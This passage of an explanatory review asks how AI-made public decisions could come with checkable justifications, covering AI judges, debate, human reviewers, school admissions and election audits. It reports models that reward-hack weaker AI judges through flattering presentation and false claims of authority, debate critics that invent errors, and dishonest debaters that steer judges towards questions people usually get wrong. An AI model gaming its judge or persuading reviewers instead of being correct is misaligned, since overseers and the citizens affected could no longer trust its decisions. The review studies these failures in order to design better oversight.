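The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of 1,024 test problems, so it lost almost no accuracy. The comparison in the last row may exaggerate the benefit. Kim and Lee built that version themselves with small models, and they acknowledge that it had no room to reason before writing its proof, which could have caused much of its loss in accuracy. They report that the translated solutions were generally shorter and better structured, but they left human evaluation for later work, and nobody has measured whether people can check these solutions more accurately.

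With this split, the panel reads a justification that need not describe how the solver reached its answer. That is acceptable if the panel can test every step. But when the solver is wrong, a translator that defends its answer is arguing for a wrong answer, just as a sneaky one would, so the appeal depends entirely on the verifier's ability to reject false arguments.

### Proving answers to a fixed checker

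In these games the verifier is itself a neural network, and nobody can list everything it will accept. *Self-proving models*, developed by Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum, avoid this problem. People write the verifier by hand, as *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes, and training changes only the model that has to convince it.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the two halves of the guarantee, which differ in strength:

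- Soundness holds for every input and every prover, as in an interactive proof.
- Success is an average. If inputs come from some distribution *μ*, the model gives a correct answer and convinces the verifier with probability at least *α*.

A self-proving model would supply the clinic's daily plan and its multipliers, and a short program would check them. Further training could make the model better at finding multipliers, but the program would reject any false claim of optimality, however the model was trained.

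A model can have a high average success rate and still fail nearly every time for one group of people. Suppose it gives valid proofs for 98% of correct benefit decisions, and the other 2% all concern people who worked abroad. The verifier still protects these people from false proofs, but none of them gets a valid one, and if unproved cases go to a slow human queue, they will all have to wait. A public body using such a model would need to measure its success rate separately for each group, and again whenever the mix of cases changed.

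### When a weaker judge gives the rewards

For many tasks, developers have neither known answers nor an exact checker, but they can have another AI model judge the outputs and use its verdicts as rewards. The model in training can then get more reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes than by doing better work, which is a form of *reward hacking*.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on grade-school mathematics with several judges, for a total of 12 model-judge pairings. Each judge saw the problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer. The table shows the results for the smaller model, which has 0.5 billion parameters, after 150 training steps. Before training, its accuracy on new problems was 33%.

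| Judge | Accuracy after training | Answers the judge accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 9% | 68% → 100% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 25% | 57% → 91% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 33% | 47% → 58% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 30% | 60% → 88% |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 21% | 59% → 94% |

Average accuracy did not rise by more than 4 points at any stage in any of the 12 pairings. When Wang rewarded the larger model for truly correct answers instead, its accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judge had limited that model's improvement. The smaller model showed no clear gain even with this reward.

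Some of the accepted errors were simple. In one solution, every step was right until the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. A person could catch that in seconds, yet the strongest judge accepted it. During training, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge's chance of catching a wrong answer from the smaller model fell from nearly three quarters to about one in seven.

Wang found little evidence that judges fail faster when the model they supervise is closer to them in ability. In two comparisons chosen in advance, the judge with the larger lead over its model was fooled sooner. How deeply a judge was eventually fooled depended more on how well it could tell right solutions from wrong ones at the start (a correlation of −0.69). But 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations, and the judges gave one-word verdicts without reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5, an AI system, ran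 all the computations and wrote the manuscript, while Wang directed the work and checked the numbers.

Google DeepMind found the same problem, and a partial remedy, in much stronger models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they kept unchanged. They used the correct answers only to measure the results.

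With the judge alone, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the rewards kept rising. The model had learned to influence the judge through presentation and false claims of authority, and the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. In debate, a second copy of the model criticised each solution before the judge ruled. If six of eight sampled verdicts favoured the solution, the copy that wrote it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the judge-only peak.

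The lasting accuracy is more useful than the extra two points, because a developer without answer labels would not see accuracy falling or know when to stop training.

Debate also gave the critic a chance to exploit the judge. In early trials, critics wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, so the researchers limited them to 150 words. Even then, critics learned to quibble over wording and rarely conceded late in training, despite instructions to confirm correct solutions. When the researchers weakened the judge, critics routinely invented errors. Letting the solution's author reply made the weak judge more reliable. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably teaches players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

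Another of their experiments is discouraging for appeals. They trained a critic with the correct answers to persuade the judge of the true verdict, but it improved slowly. The same model quickly learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when that was its only task. A critic may therefore be able to detect that a decision is wrong but unable to convince the judge.

### When a critic helps the judge

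Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, examined when a critic is useful. They measured how accurately a weaker judge labelled a stronger model's answers as right or wrong, but did not train any models. They compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the stronger model defends its own answer and nobody argues back. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. The percentages in the table are the share of tasks each model solved alone. The last column uses F1, a score from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, calculated separately for right and wrong answers and then averaged.

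| Task | Stronger model | Judge | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

The two small differences could easily be due to chance, and the first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 points with debate, while the share of right answers it rejected stayed roughly the same, which is the kind of improvement an appeal needs.

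Elasky and colleagues think two conditions explain why some pairings succeeded and others didn't. The critic must be better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge must check the critic's objection instead of merely summarising it. Neither condition held in the two unsuccessful pairings, and judges checked much less once they had a critic's input. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but a tribunal could test both conditions on old cases with known answers before introducing a critic.

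A single objection produced nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Kenton and colleagues, however, found that a reply helped their weakened judge, but their models were in training and had learned to bluff. How much a reply helps may therefore depend on how far the critic has learned to exploit the judge.

### From mathematics to public decisions

Mathematics and code are convenient for these experiments because researchers can find out which answers are right. A benefits office sometimes can too, as when tax records later show what someone earned. But nobody may ever find out whether a claimant could have held a job she never tried. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained to be checkable on problems with known answers would stay checkable on others, but they trained on only one kind of problem and did not test this.

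The problems also contain everything needed to solve them, so a judge can sometimes ignore the argument and work out the answer. An appeal panel reading a medical file, however, cannot examine the patient as she was on the day of the decision. Kenton and colleagues warn that persuasive or flattering arguments may be much harder to tell from sound ones when a question is subjective. Their results are probably most relevant to the parts of public decisions that resemble mathematics, such as calculating a pension or applying a points system. Officials could often write an exact checker for those parts, and a self-proving model would then give a stronger guarantee than a debate in front of an AI judge.

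For the remaining parts, a public body might be tempted to use the results of appeals as training rewards, since they are the nearest thing it has to correct answers. That would put the panel in the position of the frozen judge. The decider could learn which arguments the panel tends to accept, and the number of successful appeals would fall even if its decisions had not improved. This could happen unintentionally, for example if a supplier tried several versions of a model and kept the one that lost the fewest appeals. A few thousand appeals a year would influence the model much less than the huge numbers of verdicts in these experiments, but in the same direction.

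Ignoring all appeal results would also be wasteful, because some reveal real errors. A reasonable compromise is to train only on reversals that rest on a fact someone has confirmed independently, such as a payroll entry that belonged to another person. The office could also keep a set of cases with known answers that neither the decider nor its supplier ever sees, and use them to measure how often the panel catches a wrong decision. If the panel caught a smaller share of wrong decisions while successful appeals became rarer, the decider would be getting better at persuading the panel.

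## How reliably do people carry out the checks?

Most of the theory so far assumes that people carry out each check correctly, but a panel comparing two payroll entries will sometimes read the wrong line. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Baotong Zhang, Dean Foster and João Sedoc, September 2026) presents a mathematical model that allows for such mistakes. In the model, a person questions an AI system about one fixed claim, usually with one check per round. The person rejects the claim as soon as a check fails and accepts it once enough checks have passed.

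### A reviewer who makes mistakes

The model describes each check with three probabilities:

- *q* is the highest chance that a false claim passes when the person carries out the check correctly.
- *c* is the lowest chance that the person carries it out correctly.
- *a* is the lowest chance that an honest system gives the person an answer good enough to check.

In the worst case, every slip by the person lets a false claim through, so a false claim passes one check with probability at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). A true claim passes with probability at least *ac*. After *n* checks of the same kind, the panel accepts a false claim with probability at most (1 − *c*(1 − *q*))ⁿ and a true claim with probability at least (*ac*)ⁿ.

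Both probabilities fall as *n* grows, because each extra check can expose a false claim but can also make a true claim fail by accident. Suppose each check exposes a false claim half the time, the system always answers properly, and the panel carries out 95% of its checks correctly.

| Number of checks | False claims accepted, at most | True claims rejected, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 5% |
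| 3 | 14% | 14% |
| 5 | 4% | 23% |
| 8 | 0.6% | 34% |

A tribunal therefore needs two targets, one for each kind of error. To accept at most 5% of false claims, it needs at least five checks, but to reject at most 10% of true ones, it can run at most two, so no number of checks guarantees both. If the panel carried out 99% of its checks correctly, any number from five to ten would meet both targets.

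A second opinion can also solve the problem. Suppose a different person repeats every failed check, and the panel rejects the claim only if both find a failure. If their mistakes are independent, five checks at 95% reliability accept just under 5% of false claims and reject about 1% of true ones. This adds little work, because only the failed checks need a second person.

Mistakes also make it harder for random checks to find a single broken requirement. In an example from Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, a conference timetable has 100 requirements and the organiser gets 90% of the checks right. The organiser then needs 332 passes in a row to reach the 5% target, and by then would almost certainly have made a mistake, even if the timetable was perfect.

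### Five small checks or one large one

Splitting one large check into several small ones helps if the small ones are much easier. The paper's example is a *matrix product*, which combines two tables of numbers into a third. Here is a tiny version. Treatment X takes 2 nurse-hours and no doctor-hours, and treatment Y takes 1 nurse-hour and 3 doctor-hours. The north clinic gave X once and Y twice. The south clinic gave X three times and Y four times. The decider reports these totals:

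| Clinic | Nurse-hours | Doctor-hours |
|---|---|---|
| North | 4 | 6 |
| South | 10 | 13 |

The last figure should be 12. The panel could recalculate all four totals or use a test that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977. In the test, the panel tosses a coin for each kind of staff and counts only the kinds whose coin lands heads.

If both coins land heads, the panel counts all hours together. X then takes 2 hours and Y takes 4, so the north clinic should have used 2 + 8 = 10 hours and the south clinic 6 + 16 = 22. The decider's figures add up to 10 and 23, which reveals the error. The panel would also find it by counting only doctors' hours, but not by counting only nurses' hours or no hours at all. The test therefore catches this error half the time, and for tables of any size it catches a wrong product at least half the time.

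The test saves no work on a table this small. For tables with 20 rows and 20 columns, multiplying everything takes 15,600 additions and multiplications, while five rounds of the test take 11,700. The paper compares the two methods using the same calculating tool, the same total effort, and targets of 5% for false claims and 10% for true ones.

| Method | False product accepted, at most | True product rejected, at most |
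|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything once | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| Five rounds of the test | 3.3% | 8.9% |

Multiplying everything misses the first target here, though it would be a perfect test if nobody made mistakes. Five rounds meet both targets. Four would accept too many false products, and six would reject too many true ones.

The advantage of small checks depends on how much easier each one is than the full multiplication. A true product has to pass all five rounds, so each round must be about 99% reliable, while a single check would need only 95%. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc assume that a person is 99% reliable on the small checks and 94% on the full multiplication. The full multiplication would also have met both targets if they had assumed half as much mental load for it.

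These reliability figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. In the simulations in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, one language model questioned another, and no people took part. Measuring people's average reliability would not be enough, because the guarantee holds only if *c* is a lower bound on their reliability whatever the system does. A system could give accurate answers in a layout that makes people more likely to make mistakes.

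### People judging AI debates

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people on a harder task, deciding who is right after hearing the arguments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports five experiments with 507 people. The questions were about scientific developments that few of them knew much about, such as 3D-printed organs and mirror-image molecules. Each person chose between a true statement and a false one, then chose again after reading a debate. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers told participants not to look anything up.

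In the main debate experiment, accuracy among 92 people rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. Another 80 people questioned a single AI consultant, which defended the false statement about half the time. Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily explain, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

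Guessing would get 50% right. The debate group started below that, perhaps because the researchers wrote the false statements to sound plausible. It finished with 53 right answers out of 92, and a group of 92 people who guessed would do at least that well about 9% of the time. Debate clearly improved people's answers, but it may not have left them much better than chance.

Participants' earlier beliefs strongly affected their accuracy. Some began with a false general belief, for example that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Debate raised their accuracy on the specific question from 20% to 44%, so most still chose the wrong statement. Participants with the right general belief went from 62% to 70%, a gain small enough to be chance.

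*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied stronger beliefs. Its 68 judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, assessed factual claims about the disease. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant and could cite reference sources, and the judges could ask questions. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and went from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancy sessions.

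In the consultancy sessions, one-sided argument often changed judges' minds, and only somewhat more often when it favored the right answer. Judges who started with the right answer gave it up in about half of the sessions where the consultant argued for the wrong one. Judges who started with the wrong answer switched in about three quarters of the sessions where the consultant argued for the right one.

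Consultancy hurt people with mainstream views most, lowering their accuracy from 63% to 56%. Sceptics became more accurate with both methods, and the difference between the methods was small enough to be due to chance.

Rahman and colleagues also compared the judges' confidence with their accuracy, using the *Brier score*, which is the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and someone who always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate, which is better than that baseline, and 0.335 after consultancy, which is worse.

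An accuracy above 50% isn't enough for an appeal panel to correct more errors than it introduces. When 5% of appealed decisions are wrong, the panel must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. The table converts the experimental results into this ratio, assuming judges are equally accurate on right and wrong decisions.

| Experiment | Final accuracy | Ratio |
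|---|---|---|
| Carro, consultancy | 48.8% | 0.95 |
| Carro, debate | 57.6% | 1.4 |
| Rahman, consultancy | 60.0% | 1.5 |
| Rahman, debate | 70.1% | 2.3 |

Even with a ratio of 2.3, appeals would reduce errors only if at least about 30% of the appealed decisions were wrong. A panel that listens to a debate and picks a winner is therefore a poor check on a decider that is usually right.

These judges had an unusually hard job, however, because unlike an appeal panel, they could not open a record or test a claim themselves. The participants also had nothing at stake, and the claims were short factual statements with no case file. The results are therefore mainly evidence of how well people judge arguments, and only weak evidence of how well they carry out a specific check.

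### What explanations can do

Many designers of AI systems have hoped that explanations would help people notice mistakes. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reviews the conflicting experiments and proposes that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. On this account, a description of how the system reasoned does not help by itself, even if it is clear and accurate.

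A benefits system might highlight the phrases in a medical file that most influenced its decision, but the panel would still have to work out whether the claimant could do a job. Fok and Weld argue that for most tasks, no kind of explanation makes an AI's answer easy to verify. This would explain why a person working with an AI adviser rarely does better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

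They also distinguish two ways to judge whether someone relies on an AI system appropriately. The first is by outcome: whether the person followed the system when it was right and rejected its advice when it was wrong. The second is by strategy: whether following the system was sensible given what the person could know. A panel that always deferred to a decider with 95% accuracy would have a sensible strategy, but it would never correct an error. Training people to "trust the system appropriately" could therefore produce such a panel, which claimants should fear.

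Explanations can also do harm. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* summarises a 2024 fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, in which explanations from a language model made people faster but led them to accept convincingly wrong answers. It also covers 2021 work by Buçinca and colleagues, in which *cognitive forcing* reduced over-reliance more than explanations alone did. Cognitive forcing makes people think before they accept a system's advice, for instance by having them decide for themselves first. Before seeing the decider's account of a payroll record, a panel could similarly write down what the record would have to show. This would not help with a question the panel could not answer anyway.

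Breaking an argument into small steps does not guarantee that people can judge it. In 2020, Saunders and colleagues gave each judge only one step of an argument. According to the same summary, the judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. This is a problem for debate protocols that end with a person judging one small question. A step such as "the operation restored her mobility, so the specialist's earlier note no longer applies" looks reasonable until the judge learns that the note was about the other hip. The judge needs enough context to see what could be wrong, but each added page makes the check slower and less reliable.

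Critics can supply some of that context. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues found that critiques written by a model helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. A critique is probably more useful to a panel than a longer explanation from the decider, because it shows the panel where to look.

Governments often require officials to oversee algorithms without giving them anything they can verify. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 such policies. Green concluded that people generally cannot carry out the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies can make faulty systems look legitimate. He proposed requiring agencies to show that a form of oversight works before they rely on it. An official who receives a risk score and a list of contributing factors can legally disagree with the score but has little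 basis for doing so. More training on how the algorithm works would not change that unless it also gave the official a way to test the score.

### Mistakes that people share

A panel can reduce random mistakes by repeating a check, but some mistakes are systematic. Suppose a fraud test flags every dishonest claimant and 5% of honest ones, and one claimant in 1,000 is dishonest. The test then flags about 50 honest claimants for every dishonest one, so roughly 98% of flagged claimants are honest. Many people would still say that a flagged claimant is probably dishonest, and they would probably give the same wrong answer if asked again.

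A dishonest debater could exploit this by steering the debate towards a question that people usually get wrong, which is a form of *judge hacking*. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues showed in 2026 that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and proposed diverse juries as a possible remedy. A jury is practical when a debate ends in one small question, since nine people can each spend five minutes on it.

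Whether a jury helps depends on how common the mistake is. If each juror independently has a 30% chance of getting the question wrong, a majority of nine will be wrong about 10% of the time. If each has a 60% chance, the majority will be wrong about 73% of the time, which is worse than one juror. Drawing jurors from different backgrounds helps when a misconception is common in one group but rare in the population as a whole. It does not help with the fraud test if most people of every background make the same mistake. In that case a tribunal needs a written method for the calculation, or a juror with the right training whose reasons the others can check.

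There is some evidence that combining votes helps. After their experiment, Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three, whose members never had to reach a verdict together. The groups' majority votes were right 62.5% of the time, up from 43.1% before the debate. Weighting each vote by the person's stated confidence gave 65.3%, up from 45.8%. That is the study's best result for people, but it is only 15 points above guessing, and its ratio of wrong to right reversals would be about 1.9.

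Real discussion did not improve accuracy. In another of the experiments, participants talked in small groups for three to ten minutes after reading a debate. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Discussion led about as many people to abandon a right answer as to adopt one. A tribunal would therefore benefit from recording each member's view before they discuss the case.

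Discussion can do more harm than good when panel members think alike. Carro and colleagues saw this in panels of AI judges, but they did not vary the diversity of their human groups. In panels of three copies of one model, minority judges who had the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while those who had the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. With seven copies, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. The pattern reversed in panels of seven judges drawn at random from five different models, where minority judges abandoned right answers 11.1% of the time and corrected wrong ones 27.8% of the time. The judges in these mixed panels were also assigned different personalities, so it is unclear which kind of difference mattered.

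The debaters in these experiments defended statements that the researchers had assigned, so they could not search for the question most likely to mislead a jury, as a superhuman system might. A jury that does well on average could therefore still fail in the cases where a dishonest system has the most to gain.

### Checks that suit people

People are most likely to carry out a check well when it involves little material, a fixed standard and a result others can reproduce. Examples are comparing a name and date in two records, confirming that a listed care home has no ground-floor room, or following a short calculation with a calculator. In a study by Kirchner and colleagues, raters got better at judging mathematics solutions when training made the solutions easier to follow, which suggests that the form of the evidence matters even when the reviewers stay the same.

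People do much worse when they have to judge whether a long argument is convincing overall, or whether its author is honest. In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many false claims the partner had made. People's confidence in their own judgments is a better guide, but only after debate. In Carro's debate experiments, judgments made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgments were that confident.

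Questions of judgment, such as whether a flat suits someone with a bad hip, fall in between. Reviewers can visit the flat and compare it with written criteria, but if five careful people split three to two, there may be no correct answer for *c* to measure. The tribunal can still ask whether the decider predicted how such people would split, but it should not treat one reviewer's disagreement as proof that the decider was wrong.

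The tribunal, not the decider, should also choose how to present the evidence. A standard form could give the location of a record, the relevant entry and the rule that entry is supposed to meet, with no space for argument. This would leave the decider fewer ways to make a check confusing, and would make results comparable between cases.

To be 95% confident that its reviewers' error rate was below 1%, a tribunal would need them to check 299 cases with known answers without a mistake. Some of the test cases should come from an AI system that has tried to make the check as confusing as its format allows, because reviewers who do well on ordinary cases may fail on those.

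## Which government decisions can come with a checkable justification?

People are most reliable when a check is small and its standard is fixed, so the proposal suits decisions that someone can break down into checks of that kind. A decision qualifies if it meets these conditions:

- Agreed rule: people have settled in advance exactly what would make the decision correct.
- Inspectable inputs: the reviewer can look at the facts the rule uses, or at a random sample of them, at a source the decider does not control.
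- Short test: a person, or simple software that the reviewer has reason to trust, can apply the rule to those facts in the time available.

The decision to stop a woman's payments because of her March earnings meets all of these conditions. Inspectable inputs are usually the hardest condition to meet, because a decider that supplies its own facts can give a valid proof of a wrong decision.

### School places

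Suppose two schools, North and South, have two places each, and five pupils apply. The council takes the pupils in order of test score and gives each a place at the school they prefer among those with places left. Economists call this rule *serial dictatorship*.

| Pupil | Score | First choice | Second choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 90 | North | South | North |
| Ben | 85 | South | North | South |
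| Cem | 80 | North | South | North |
| Dot | 75 | North | South | South |
| Eli | 60 | South | North | No place |

The council then publishes each school's *cutoff*, the lowest score among the pupils it admitted, which is 80 for North and 75 for South. Dot, who wanted North, can see that her score of 75 was too low. Eli can see that his 60 was below both cutoffs. With these two numbers, every pupil can check their own result without seeing anyone else's score or knowing how the council's software works.

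Now suppose South gives Dot's place to Eli and announces a cutoff of 80. Dot's score is below both cutoffs, so nothing looks wrong to her. Eli knows South admitted him with 60, but he has no reason to complain. South can hide the cheat even from him if it sends each family the cutoff by letter, telling Dot it was 80 and Eli it was 60. Then no pupil can see the cheat alone, but Dot and Eli would discover it by comparing letters.

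*Improving Transparency and Verifiability in School Admissions* distinguishes two problems. Verifiability concerns whether the authority computed a pupil's place correctly, and transparency concerns whether it used the promised procedure at all. Publishing cutoffs addresses verifiability. According to the economist Hakimov, if the authority publishes cutoffs and runs admissions in predictable stages, pupils can also detect a switched procedure or false information, because each pupil learns something from taking part.

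Authorities do break their own rules. In Chicago, auditors examined more than 18,200 elementary school admissions from 2016–17, and nearly 6,900 failed the audit, according to *A Theory of Auditability for Allocation Mechanisms* (Grigoryan and Möller, 2023). Some may have failed because of paperwork errors, but one principal had improperly admitted her own four children, a niece and a nephew. In Boston, a pupil's tutor found an error that the school system's audit had missed. In Gothenburg, a new computer system miscalculated distances to schools in 2020 and assigned nearly 450 pupils wrongly, according to *Credibility in School Choice* (Sirguiado and Xie, 2026).

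### How many pupils have to compare notes?

Grigoryan and Möller (2024), in *Auditability in School Choice*, measure how hard it is for applicants to expose such departures. A group of applicants detects a departure if the announced rule could not have produced the group's results, whatever everyone outside the group had scored or preferred. The rule's *auditability index* is the size of the smallest group that is enough in the worst case. If *θ* is everyone's scores and preferences, *φ*(*θ*) the assignment the rule requires and *μ* a different assignment, the index is

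max over *θ* and *μ* ≠ *φ*(*θ*) of min { |*A*| : the group *A* detects *μ* }.

Serial dictatorship has an index of two. If an assignment departs from it, some pupils are in the wrong school. Everyone who scored above the highest-scoring of these pupils is in the right school, so the place she should have had was still free when her turn came and must have gone to someone with a lower score. Those two pupils together can prove the departure. In the example, they are Dot and Eli.

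The two families who together hold the evidence still have to find each other. Among 10,000 applicants there are about 50 million pairs, and perhaps only one pair has the evidence. Families comparing notes at random would probably never find it, but an auditor with the full list of scores, preferences and places could find it in seconds.

Many cities instead use *deferred acceptance*, partly because families can safely rank schools in their true order of preference. Each pupil applies to her first choice. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority and rejects the rest, who then apply to their next choice. This continues until no school rejects anyone. The index for this rule equals the total number of applicants, so some errors can be detected only if all the applicants pool their information.

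Suppose three schools, North, South and West, have one place each. Amy wants North, then South. Bob wants South, then North. Cara wants West. North gives priority to Bob, then Cara, then Amy, while South gives priority to Amy, then Cara, then Bob. No two pupils have the same first choice, so each pupil should get their first choice.

Suppose the council swaps Amy and Bob by mistake. Each sees that the place they wanted went to someone with higher priority, so neither has an obvious complaint. Even if they learn that they both want to swap, they cannot prove an error, because the result would have been correct if Cara had applied to North first. She would have displaced Amy, who would have displaced Bob at South, and Bob would then have displaced Cara at North, leaving her with West. Only Cara knows that she never applied to North. In a larger example, every other pupil would have to confirm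 the same thing.

Even with this error, nobody lost a place to a pupil with lower priority, and no school left empty a place that somebody wanted. An assignment with these properties is *stable*. Möller (2026), in *Transparent matching mechanisms*, proves that an authority that announces deferred acceptance can depart from it undetected only by producing stable assignments. A council can therefore prove to pupils that none of them lost a place to someone with lower priority, even if it cannot prove that each of them got the best school the rule allowed.

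The swap also hurts Amy and Bob and helps nobody, so a corrupt official would have no motive for it. Sirguiado and Xie count only departures that help at least one pupil. By that standard, officials using deferred acceptance cannot hide favouritism as long as every pupil can see the whole assignment. But if pupils see only their own results, which the researchers think is closer to current practice, deferred acceptance gives officials more room for hidden favouritism than two rival methods do. Lotteries are another weakness, because pupils who cannot see the draw cannot tell whether officials followed it. In 2015, school officials in Washington, D.C., approved seven requests from politically connected families to bypass the city's lottery.

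### Reserved places and false addresses

Cutoffs are harder to use when a school reserves some places for a particular group. Suppose the cutoff is 80 for open places and 70 for reserved ones. A pupil from the group who scores 74 must have a reserved place, but one who scores 85 meets both cutoffs and cannot tell which kind of place she has. This matters because a school could use up reserved places on pupils who would have got in anyway.

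In *Verifiable affirmative action in centralized school admissions*, Hu and Zhang (2025) look for methods that let every pupil use her own score and the cutoffs to confirm both her school and whether her place is open or reserved. Essentially only two such methods also fill both types of place together and make it safe for pupils to rank schools honestly. One treats a pupil as holding a reserved place whenever she meets the reserved cutoff. The other, which Hu and Zhang recommend, treats her as holding an open place whenever she meets the open cutoff, so reserved places go only to pupils who needed them.

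Their result assumes that the published cutoffs are true, so it would not expose South's trick or settle a case like one in Shenzhen in 2025, where a family reportedly found that an ineligible pupil had received a reserved place they believed was their daughter's.

Eligibility often depends on facts families report themselves, such as where they live. In England, investigations of false addresses have led schools to withdraw offers. Checking every claim is expensive, so *Selective Verification of Priority Claims in School Choice* (Bansal, Ertemel and colleagues, 2026) works out which claims an authority can leave unchecked without changing the result. If a school would admit a pupil whether or not she lives nearby, the authority does not need to check her address. In the paper's main simulation, checking only the claims that could change the result took about one check per pupil, 76% fewer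 than checking every claim.

An authority that checked only the pupils who held places at the end could still miss a false claim that affected the result. A pupil with a false claim may have displaced another pupil early in the process and then lost the place herself, after the displaced pupil had applied elsewhere.

### Election results

Outsiders can check a reported election result by examining randomly drawn paper ballots. In a *risk-limiting audit*, auditors keep drawing ballots until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough, or they count every ballot by hand. The *risk limit* is the maximum chance that the audit stops without a full hand count when the reported winner actually lost.

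Suppose machines counted a million ballots and reported a 60–40 win. The auditors choose a risk limit of 5% and proceed as follows:

1. They start with a score of 1.
2. They draw a ballot at random. If it is for the reported winner, they multiply the score by 1.2, which is 60% divided by 50%. If it is for the loser, they multiply by 0.8, which is 40% divided by 50%.
3. They repeat this until the score reaches 20 or they decide to count everything.

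If the race was a tie, the average multiplier is (1.2 + 0.8)/2 = 1, so the score does not tend to grow. If the reported winner actually lost, the average is below 1. In either case, by a theorem in probability, the score has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If the reported result is right, the score usually climbs quickly. For example, 90 ballots for the reported winner and 60 for the loser give 1.2⁹⁰ × 0.8⁶⁰, or about 20.5, and the auditors can stop.

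Close races require much larger samples, because the sample size grows with 1 divided by the square of the margin. A *comparison audit* needs fewer ballots because it checks each drawn ballot against the machine's record of that ballot. Each wrong record can change the margin by at most two votes, so in a race with a margin of 2 percentage points, at least 1% of the records must be wrong for the reported winner to have lost. By the earlier formula for spot checks, if 299 drawn ballots all match their records, that is enough for 95% confidence in the reported winner.

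| Reported result | Ballots drawn without machine records, on average | Ballots compared with records, if all match |
|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | about 150 | 29 |
| 55–45 | about 600 | 59 |
| 51–49 | about 15,000 | 299 |
| 50.5–49.5 | about 60,000 | 598 |

According to *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026), many election officials prefer comparison audits because of the cost of auditing very close races. Auditors also need a manifest, an inventory of the ballots in each batch, to draw ballots at random. The paper suggests certifying this inventory statistically. In its model of a California race with a 3% margin, this cuts the time for a comparison audit by a factor of about 438 and the time for an audit without machine records by a factor of about 27.

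These audits are unusually strong certificates because they work even if the counting software is faulty or malicious. But they rely on the paper ballots being authentic. If someone replaced ballots before the audit, the audit would probably confirm the false result.

### Deriving a winner from agreed principles

An audit can confirm the vote count, but people may still disagree about how votes should determine a winner. *Explainability in Mechanism Design* (Suryanarayana, Sarne and Kraus, 2022) describes work by Boixel and Endriss for committees that cannot agree on a voting rule but do agree on some principles, called *axioms*. A computer looks for steps that each apply one axiom and together leave only one possible winner.

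For example, five councillors rank three sites for a clinic.

| Councillor | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Abbey | Bridge | Castle |
| 2 | Castle | Bridge | Abbey |
| 3 | Bridge | Abbey | Castle |
| 4 | Castle | Abbey | Bridge |
| 5 | Abbey | Castle | Bridge |

They accept that two exactly opposite rankings produce a tie between all the sites, and that if only one person votes, her favourite wins. They also accept that if two groups, voting separately, have any winners in common, exactly those sites win when the groups vote together. The justification then runs:

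1. Councillors 1 and 2 have opposite rankings, so all three sites tie between them.
2. The same is true of councillors 3 and 4.
3. Both pairs have all three sites as winners, so the four councillors together also produce a three-way tie.
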